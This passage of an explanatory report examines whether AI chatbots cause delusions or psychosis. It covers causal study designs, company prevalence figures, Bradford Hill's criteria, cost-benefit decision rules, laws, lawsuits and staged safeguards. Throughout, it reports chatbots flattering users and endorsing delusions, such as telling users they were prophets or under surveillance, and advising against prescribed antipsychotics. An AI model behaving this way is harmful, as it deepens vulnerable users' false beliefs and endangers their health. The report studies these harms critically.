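Studies of chat logs would be more informative if they also included people who did not become deluded. Researchers could match each affected person with someone of similar age who used the same model for as many hours, then compare their chats from the weeks before the affected person's first delusional message. If the chatbot had flattered both people equally, flattery alone would be a poor explanation for the delusion. Even if it had flattered the affected person more, that person might have prompted the flattery by writing about grander ideas.

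The randomness with which language models usually choose their words offers a partial solution to this, because the same conversation can receive different replies. A company that still had the original model could rerun a conversation many times from a given point and count how often the reply endorsed the delusion. At some points, about half the replies would. Chance then determined whether the real user received an endorsement at such a point, so neither lost sleep nor a predisposition could have affected it.

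In an invented example, researchers find 2,000 such points. At 1,000 of them, the chatbot happened to endorse the user's delusion, and 30% of these users endorsed it themselves in their next message. At the other 1,000, the chatbot replied more cautiously, and 24% did. Apart from chance variation, the replies caused the difference of 6 percentage points. Researchers wouldn't have to expose vulnerable people to anything new, because the replies were already chosen at random.

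Outsiders would find this very difficult because the rerun has to use the same version of the model, with the same hidden instructions and the same memory of the user. *DelusionEval* could not ensure this.

Like the product tests described earlier, the method could also miss delusions that users still hold but have stopped mentioning. Only a longer randomised trial could show whether a style of reply affects illness.

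### What OpenAI's 0.07% counts

The 0.07% estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of these signs, reviewed them with outside clinicians and used them to identify matching conversations. It called the result an "initial analysis" that might change materially.

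Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, cited the figure alongside ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Multiplying the two gives about 560,000 people a week. At the Danish rate used earlier, only about 4,600 of those users would develop schizophrenia or a related disorder in an average week, roughly 120 times fewer. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people psychotic.

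The Danish rate is an incidence, so it counts new cases, while OpenAI's figure also includes people who have been ill for twenty years. If one user in 200 had a long-term illness involving psychosis or mania, that would be 4 million people. If one in seven of them showed signs of it in their messages in a given week, they would account for OpenAI's whole estimate. Nor can we get a yearly total by adding up the weekly figures, because it could be anywhere from 560,000 people, if the same people appeared every week, to 29 million, if they were different each week.

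Many of the flagged users may not be ill. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would make up about 0.05% of all users, which is most of the 0.07% flagged. The post does not give the system's error rate.

An excess would be the cases beyond those that would have occurred without chatbots. Estimating it would require the same measurement in similar people who don't use chatbots, but those people leave no chat messages to analyse. Comparing versions of ChatGPT would be easier. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not report whether fewer users showed signs of psychosis afterwards. The company does not appear to have updated the 0.07% figure since.

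Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published newer figures in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). AI models rated 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude told users that they really were under surveillance or were prophets. In 0.048% of all the conversations, or about 720, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The researchers think this is probably an undercount, since people seldom return to report what they did.

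Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users based on signs they showed, while Anthropic counted conversations based on the chatbot's replies. Anthropic's severe category also includes made-up facts, which can mislead someone without involving a delusion.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated, and found that potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because of a change in Claude, in its users or in the kind of person who leaves a rating. To protect privacy, they analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone from one week to the next, as a study of causes would have to do.

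### Logs with medical records

Above all, the logs lack a reliable record of who became ill and when. Moore's group had no diagnoses. In January 2026 UCSF announced a joint study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma hopes to find patterns that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The study was due to start later in 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

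If patients start writing to a chatbot at 4 a.m. two weeks before a manic episode, the chatbot could suggest that they see a doctor, whether or not it was keeping them awake. The study may therefore find useful warning signs without showing whether chatbot use causes the episodes. It will also cover only people who are already patients, so it is better suited to showing whether chatbots worsen an illness than whether they start one.

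Hospitals can collect chat logs without a company's help, because patients can often download their own. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask every patient with a new psychosis or mania which chatbots they use, for how long and how late at night, and whether the clinician may read the transcripts. Researchers would need to ask patients with other illnesses the same questions for comparison. They would also need many hospitals, since the Vanderbilt search covered about 40 months and found only 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

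For larger studies, the companies would have to take part. Moore's group asks them to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nothing bad happened. Even borderline cases are a selected group, however. A study of causes would need at least the following:

| What the company would share | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A random sample of users, as well as those it has flagged | Comparison with ordinary use |
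| Start and end times of each session | Dose, and a rough measure of sleep |
| Model version, hidden instructions, memory setting and any product test the user was in | Potency, and changes that users did not choose |
| A label for each message showing whether it endorses a delusion, with the labels' error rate | The order in which user and chatbot took up an idea |
| Warnings shown and conversations moved to another model | Changes in the exposure caused by the user's own symptoms |

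OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had begun to move sensitive conversations to safer models, so people who seem ill will receive more cautious replies than other users. A researcher who did not know this might conclude that cautious models make people ill.

Researchers could link these data to health records as follows:

1. They invite a large number of people while they are well, and ask for separate permission to use their chatbot data and their medical records.
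2. An independent organisation receives the names from both sides and replaces them with a random code.
3. The company labels the messages on its own computers and sends only labels, times and settings. The health service sends dates of diagnoses, prescriptions and emergency visits.
4. Researchers analyse the combined data on a secure system and take out only totals.

The company would then not learn who had a diagnosis, and the health service would not see any conversations. Asking early matters because someone may be unable to give valid consent during a psychosis. But people who are already a little suspicious would be the most likely to refuse, and they may be among those at greatest risk. The researchers could estimate how much this matters if the health service told them how many of the people who refused developed psychosis, without identifying anyone.

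### Objections to sharing

A year of chatbot conversations can reveal far more than a record of cannabis use. It may include a person's sexual fantasies, crimes and quarrels, and secrets about relatives who never agreed to share them. Removing names offers limited protection, because an unusual enough story can identify the person who told it. Mehta and colleagues therefore plan to release only the yes-or-no labels, without the text or times. Other researchers could use the labels to check the two-way model, but not to test whether lost sleep explains its results.

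Labelling messages can also cause harm. The same paper warns that companies could use similar methods to profile vulnerable people or keep them talking, and that a wrong label might lead to a restricted account or an unwanted intervention. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages its system flagged as delusional were not. Labels with that error rate may be good enough for comparing thousands of people, but a company should not use them to make decisions about an individual.

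Even when the data stay with the companies, strangers are already reading some chatbot conversations without the specific consent that a medical study would require. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

The companies have their own reasons to refuse. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused OpenAI of harms that included delusions and suicide, and a study that found an effect would help the people suing. Given this conflict of interest, a company should not choose which users enter the sample or whether the results are published. Regulators could take both decisions away from companies without asking for the text of conversations, although someone would still have to read some conversations, with the users' permission, to check the labels.

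## How much evidence is enough to change a chatbot's design

Linking chat logs to medical records would take years, and companies release new models every few months, so designers have to decide how agreeable to make the next version before the results arrive. Phillips and Goodman (2004) point out in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* that taking no action is also a decision in health policy generally, and the same applies to leaving a chatbot's design alone. Whether chatbots cause psychosis is a purely factual question, but the decision to change them also depends on how much harm the change might prevent and what drawbacks it would have.

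### Nine viewpoints on causation

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped link smoking to lung cancer, discussed both questions in a lecture, *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965). He listed nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal. Sixty years later, *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* rated the evidence on cannabis from each viewpoint.

| Viewpoint | What to ask | Support for causation, cannabis (2025) |
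|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? | Strong |
| Consistency | Have different researchers, places and methods given the same answer? | High |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this illness and not with many others? | Moderate |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | High |
| Biological gradient | Does the risk rise with the dose? | High |
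| Plausibility | Is there a known way in which it could happen? | Moderate |
| Coherence | Does causation fit what else is known about the illness? | Moderate |
| Experiment | Does the illness become rarer when people reduce the exposure? | Lacking |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Moderate |

The 2025 review treats causation as more likely the more of these criteria an association meets. But Hill wrote that none of the nine could settle the matter and that none was indispensable. He meant them to help answer whether anything other than causation would explain the facts equally well. Phillips and Goodman complain that textbooks turned the list into a checklist anyway, without a method for deciding when a criterion is met.

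Some of the ratings for cannabis are hard to defend. The review calls the association strong because all the studies were positive, but that makes it consistent. Hill judged strength by the size of the ratio. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and he thought any other habit that could explain such a gap would be easy to spot. They died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate, and he could easily imagine that exercise or diet was responsible for that difference. The pooled odds ratio for cannabis, 2.88, is much closer to the figure for coronary thrombosis.

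Consistency is also less reassuring if the studies share a flaw. Hill gives the example of a researcher who asks ulcer patients and hernia patients about recent crises at home. Someone whose wife has just left still needs an urgent operation for a perforated ulcer, but may put off a hernia repair. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study in the same way will give the same wrong answer. Ten studies that all fail to measure an inherited vulnerability could likewise agree and all be wrong.

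The pooled studies also did not all address the same question. One measured depression and anxiety instead of psychosis, and the review describes another as a study of reverse causation. The review rates temporality high based on three longitudinal studies, including the one on depression and anxiety. It also rates biological gradient high, although it says elsewhere that nobody has proved a dose-response relationship for lasting effects.

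Confounding is the most serious problem. The review dismisses the genes shared by schizophrenia and addiction as probably a coincidence, but in the Swedish study of relatives, family background seemed to account for about two-thirds of the association. The shared vulnerability that Ksir and Hart proposed could produce high ratings for consistency, temporality and gradient even if cannabis had no effect. The review's conclusion that cannabis probably contributes to schizophrenia may well be correct, but the sibling comparisons and potency studies support it better than the nine ratings do.

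The review rates experimental evidence as lacking because it would be unethical to give people cannabis to see whether they develop schizophrenia. Hill was thinking of experiments that take a suspected cause away. He described a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 11 of whom died of nasal cancer in ten years, when normal rates would have produced less than one death. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, before anybody recognised the hazard, and no man who started work there after that year had developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill thought the case was proved. A chatbot company that changes its product has a similar chance to learn whether the old version was harmful.

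### Matching the evidence to the step

Hill thought scientists should judge causation without regard to the consequences, but that how much evidence is needed to act should depend on the action. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. He would replace a possibly carcinogenic oil in a workshop on fair evidence. He would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fatty food they enjoy.

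Phillips and Goodman agree with the principle but think the morning-sickness example was badly chosen because it ignores what pregnant women want. They also note the irony of what happened to one such drug, Bendectin, which its maker withdrew in the United States in 1983 after lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. Later research did not support the claim, and the same combination of ingredients eventually returned to the market. In the meantime, many women had gone without a useful treatment, a burden that can look small to the people deciding on such a step because it falls on others.

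Phillips and Goodman also criticise precautionary rules that restrict a product until somebody proves it safe. In their view, such rules make the same mistake as waiting for proof of harm, but with restriction as the default. They would rather compare the expected gains and losses using whatever is known, including a 50% chance that a chemical is dangerous.

### A decision rule with invented numbers

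The simplest version of this comparison is to act if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the chatbot is a cause, *H* is the harm that the step would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the step. Dividing both sides by *H* shows that *p* has to be greater than *C* / *H*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100 million users. If it causes psychosis at all, it causes 1,000 extra episodes a year, each doing $100,000 of harm. The cost of changing the design includes lost enjoyment and usefulness as well as the company's expenses.

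| Step | Episodes prevented per year, if the chatbot is a cause | Harm prevented (*H*) | Cost per year (*C*) | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 20 | $2 million | $0.1 million | 5% |
| Less sycophantic replies | 300 | $30 million | $3 million | 10% |
| Limit on long sessions | 200 | $20 million | $8 million | 40% |
| Withdrawal of the model | 600 | $60 million | $48 million | 80% |

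Suppose the probability is 30%. Making the replies less sycophantic then has an expected benefit of $9 million and costs $3 million, so the company should do it even though the chatbot is probably harmless. The cost would exceed the expected benefit by $2 million for limiting sessions and by $30 million for withdrawing the model. The warning's expected benefit easily exceeds its cost, but the expected gain is only $0.5 million, so a company that added only a warning would miss most of the available benefit.

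The size of the effect matters as much as its probability. If the chatbot caused only 100 additional episodes a year, each threshold would be ten times as high. The warning would then be justified only if the probability of causation were above 50%, and none of the other steps would be justified even if causation were certain. The lack of a large wave of hospital cases therefore makes the expensive steps harder to justify.

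Two steps can also prevent some of the same episodes. Suppose less sycophantic replies prevented 300 of the 1,000 episodes, and a limit on sessions prevented a fifth of the remaining 700. The limit would then prevent 140 episodes instead of 200, and its threshold would rise from 40% to 57%.

The example uses the same probability for every step, but in a real decision *p* should be the probability that harm arises in a way that the particular step would interrupt. If chatbots do harm mainly by keeping people awake, a session limit could help, but less flattery might not. If a chatbot only supplies the theme of a delusion, none of the four steps would prevent the illness.

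Reversible steps are safer to take on weak evidence, because a mistake does harm only until someone corrects it. A company can quickly restore an earlier style of reply. Withdrawing a model is harder to undo for users attached to it, because they may already have suffered the loss by the time it returns.

### What governments did about cannabis

Britain moved cannabis from Class B to the less serious Class C in 2004. In 2008, its Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs reviewed the evidence at the government's request. The council concluded that cannabis was probably a cause of psychotic illness, but a weak one, and most members recommended leaving it in Class C. The government returned it to Class B in January 2009 anyway, which raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years in prison to five. It cited stronger "skunk" and uncertainty about long-term damage to mental health.

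The government and its advisers largely agreed about *p*. The government's case was weak on *H*, because a longer maximum sentence prevents psychosis only if it leads people to use less cannabis or a weaker kind. Cannabis use had been falling while the drug was in Class C, so there was little reason to expect a large benefit.

Hamilton, Lloyd and colleagues (2014) later examined hospital admissions for cannabis psychosis in England. Admissions rose until 2004, fell while cannabis was in Class C and rose again after 2009, the opposite of what the government wanted. The researchers doubted that the law had caused these changes and thought policing or mental health services might explain them. The law changed across the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group to test whether it was responsible.

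Governments that legalised cannabis have tried milder measures. Since 2018 Canada has required health warnings on cannabis packages, one of which mentions psychosis and schizophrenia. The cohort and case-control studies described earlier are reasonable grounds for a warning, which costs very little. But the warnings began on the same day as legal sales, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from the effect of legalisation.

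When Vermont opened its cannabis shops in 2022, it limited flower to 30% THC and solid concentrates to 60%. The European study gives some support for limiting potency, but it classed everything from 10% THC upwards as strong, so it provides little evidence for choosing 30%, which is three times the study's cut-off.

No study seems to have measured whether Vermont's limits reduced psychosis, and Vermont alone is probably too small for such a study. At Ontario's rate, Vermont would have fewer than 500 new diagnoses of schizophrenia or unspecified psychosis a year. A 5% fall would be about 25 cases, but the yearly total can easily vary by 40 in either direction by chance.

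### What companies and lawmakers did about chatbots

OpenAI began changing ChatGPT before anyone had tested whether it caused delusions. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. In August it added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In October it announced the GPT-5 update for difficult mental health conversations, but did not report the update's effect on illness.

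OpenAI said it made the change because the replies fell short of what it wanted, and it did not cite illness among users as a reason. Under the decision rule, disappointing replies are reason enough for a change with little downside. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it cited in its announcement the small number of people still choosing the model.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), they asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. They cited several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers and the case of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs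 Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) adds that the letter followed reports of people hospitalised with psychosis.

Such cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, but testing and warnings don't require that kind of proof. A recall is much more expensive, but the attorneys general asked companies to have a procedure for one, which costs far less than an actual recall.

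State legislatures acted on similar grounds. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's law on companion chatbots in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California requires break reminders at the same interval, but only for users the company knows are minors.

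The two laws are mainly about suicide and dependence, so their effect on delusions would be indirect. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reminder changes the mind of someone who is convinced that a chatbot is conscious. Such a user might decide that the company is forcing the chatbot to deny its feelings.

General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the rules for medical software because companies do not market them as medical products (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Technological folie à deux*). The maker of a therapy app may have to provide clinical evidence that the app works, but a general-purpose chatbot can give similar advice without such evidence.

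### What a court has to decide

An American who sues over a drug's side effects must normally prove that the drug can cause the injury (general causation) and that it did so in this case (specific causation). The standard for each is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. The same two questions arise when someone sues over a delusion. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and on the facts of each case. It is also unclear whether courts will treat a chatbot as a product, since they have usually treated software as a service.

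Studies of large groups can help show whether a product causes harm in general, but they are weaker evidence about an individual. Among heavy users, the share of cases attributable to their use is a third if the risk is 1.5 times normal, half if it is doubled and two-thirds if it is tripled. Some American courts have therefore wanted studies to show that a product more than doubles the risk. In a well-known ruling of this kind, a federal appeals court rejected a claim about the drug Bendectin in 1995.

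If heavy chatbot use made psychosis 1.5 times as likely, it could cause thousands of cases, but no plaintiff who relied on that statistic alone could prove that theirs was one of them. So a company could win every lawsuit and still have good reason to change its product.

Plaintiffs can add evidence about themselves. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian entrepreneur, had used ChatGPT for nearly two years to draft emails and help with work. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the product then changed without warning and in May 2025 induced delusions in him, although he had no history of mental illness. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, of a man who became convinced over three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula.

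Brooks's case is stronger than one in which heavy use and delusions began together, because he had used ChatGPT for a long time without harm. That history suggests that something changed in 2025, but the change could have been in his life or in ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o by May, so his lawyers may need to show that the ordinary version, or another change such as ChatGPT's broader memory, was responsible.

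A plaintiff who was already ill can prove specific causation by showing that the chatbot made an episode more harmful. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He says it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He does not need to show that ChatGPT caused his bipolar disorder. A chat log could be strong evidence of encouragement, but the court would still have to judge what he would have done without that encouragement.

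No court appears to have ruled by late 2026 on whether a chatbot caused a delusion. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) expects several new suits to join them, including two by plaintiffs who say they suffered "AI-induced psychosis". In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the Connecticut deaths. That decision was about overlapping cases in state and federal court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so the judge did not rule on causation.

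Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states list encouraging delusions among the harms, and they describe sycophancy as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent. A claim of deception depends largely on what the company said and knew, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT made any particular person psychotic.

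Judges can also order a limited step before deciding who is right. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had driven the delusions of a man who was stalking her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. Blocking one account does little harm and is easy to undo, while the possible harm to her was serious.

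### What safeguards can take away

Safeguards have drawbacks for users, including some who are already lonely or ill. Dohnány and colleagues describe reports that chatbots made people happier, gave them insights without judging them and reduced suicidal thoughts. Many people face long waits for therapy, so without a chatbot they may have no help at all. The Danish search of medical records found nearly as many patients who had used chatbots constructively as patients whom chatbots might have harmed.

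A session limit would affect these people more than someone who uses a chatbot to write code. It might stop a manic person from staying up all night, but it might also end a conversation that was keeping someone else from self-harm. Dohnány and colleagues point out that socially anxious people may use chatbots to avoid others, which could hinder their recovery. So a chatbot could comfort someone in the short term but harm them over time.

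Less sycophantic replies can also go wrong if the chatbot becomes cold or starts to lecture. A novelist who wants help with a character's visions does not need advice to see a doctor, and neither does a religious person who mentions that God answered a prayer. Such mistakes could easily outnumber the useful interventions. Suppose one user in 2,000 is deluded, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

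- It correctly flags 450 of the 500 who are deluded.
- It wrongly flags 9,995 of the 999,500 who are not.

About 96% of the flagged users would not be deluded. This would be acceptable if the chatbot asked them how they had been sleeping, but not if it locked their accounts.

Warmth and agreement may be hard to separate. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistakes. A company that tries to stop its chatbot from doing this could make it less empathetic. But in Batista and Griffiths's experiment, most of the harm came from the choice of evidence rather than praise, which suggests that a chatbot could stay friendly while bringing up facts the user has overlooked.

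Another objection is that companies may never find out whether their safeguards work. Once every user gets a break reminder, there is no group without one for comparison. The company may also have little reason to study the reminder, because it can already tell a court or legislature that it has acted, and a finding of no benefit would be embarrassing. The reminder could then stay for years, annoying users and taking the place of something more effective.

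### Releasing safeguards in stages

A company can answer much of this criticism by introducing each safeguard gradually and choosing at random who gets it first. As in the patient trial proposed earlier, the people still waiting would face no new risk. Before starting, the company should publish what it expects to improve, what might get worse and what result would make it stop the rollout.

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose several safeguards that would suit this approach, including break prompts, sleep nudges and quick connection to human help in a crisis. Each needs its own measures of success and of downsides.

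| Safeguard | Intended effect to measure | Possible cost to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Break prompts and sleep nudges | Longer breaks from the chatbot at night, longer sleep | Users moving to another chatbot |
| Less sycophantic replies | Fewer endorsed delusions, milder symptoms in volunteers | Loneliness, users hiding their beliefs |
| Connection to human help | More people reaching a doctor or helpline | False alarms, fewer people confiding thoughts of suicide |

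In the invented example, a limit on long sessions was not worth adopting for everyone at a probability of 30%. Trying it on a tenth of users for three months would cost at most:

$8 million × 1/10 × 1/4 = $0.2 million

A change can be worth testing even when the evidence does not yet justify making it permanent. If the trial showed for certain whether the limit worked, there would be a 30% chance that the company would keep it and gain $12 million a year ($20 million of harm prevented minus the $8 million cost), so the expected gain would be $3.6 million a year. A trial with a one-in-ten chance of settling the question would still be worth $360,000 in the first year.

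Counting diagnoses alone would not be enough to show whether the limit prevents psychosis. At the Danish rate, about 750 of 10 million users would develop schizophrenia or a related disorder in three months, and the limit would prevent about five psychotic episodes. The company would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as sleep, missed medication and symptoms in volunteers at high risk.

Before the trial, the probability that the chatbot is a cause is 30%, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A finding that users with the limit slept more and had milder symptoms might be four times as likely if the chatbot is a cause as if it is not. That finding would raise the odds to 1.71, a probability of 63%. The limit would then be worth adopting for everybody, but it would still not be worth withdrawing the model. A finding of no benefit might be half as likely if the chatbot is a cause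 as if it is not, and it would lower the probability to 18%. The company could then drop the limit and keep the less sycophantic replies.

Companies should make some changes without waiting for a trial. In two of the clinical cases described earlier, a chatbot advised a patient against prescribed antipsychotic medication. Doctors already know that stopping such medication can bring on a relapse, and users lose almost nothing if a chatbot tells them to talk to their doctor before stopping. A company should make that change for everyone at once and use staged releases for safeguards whose benefits are less certain.
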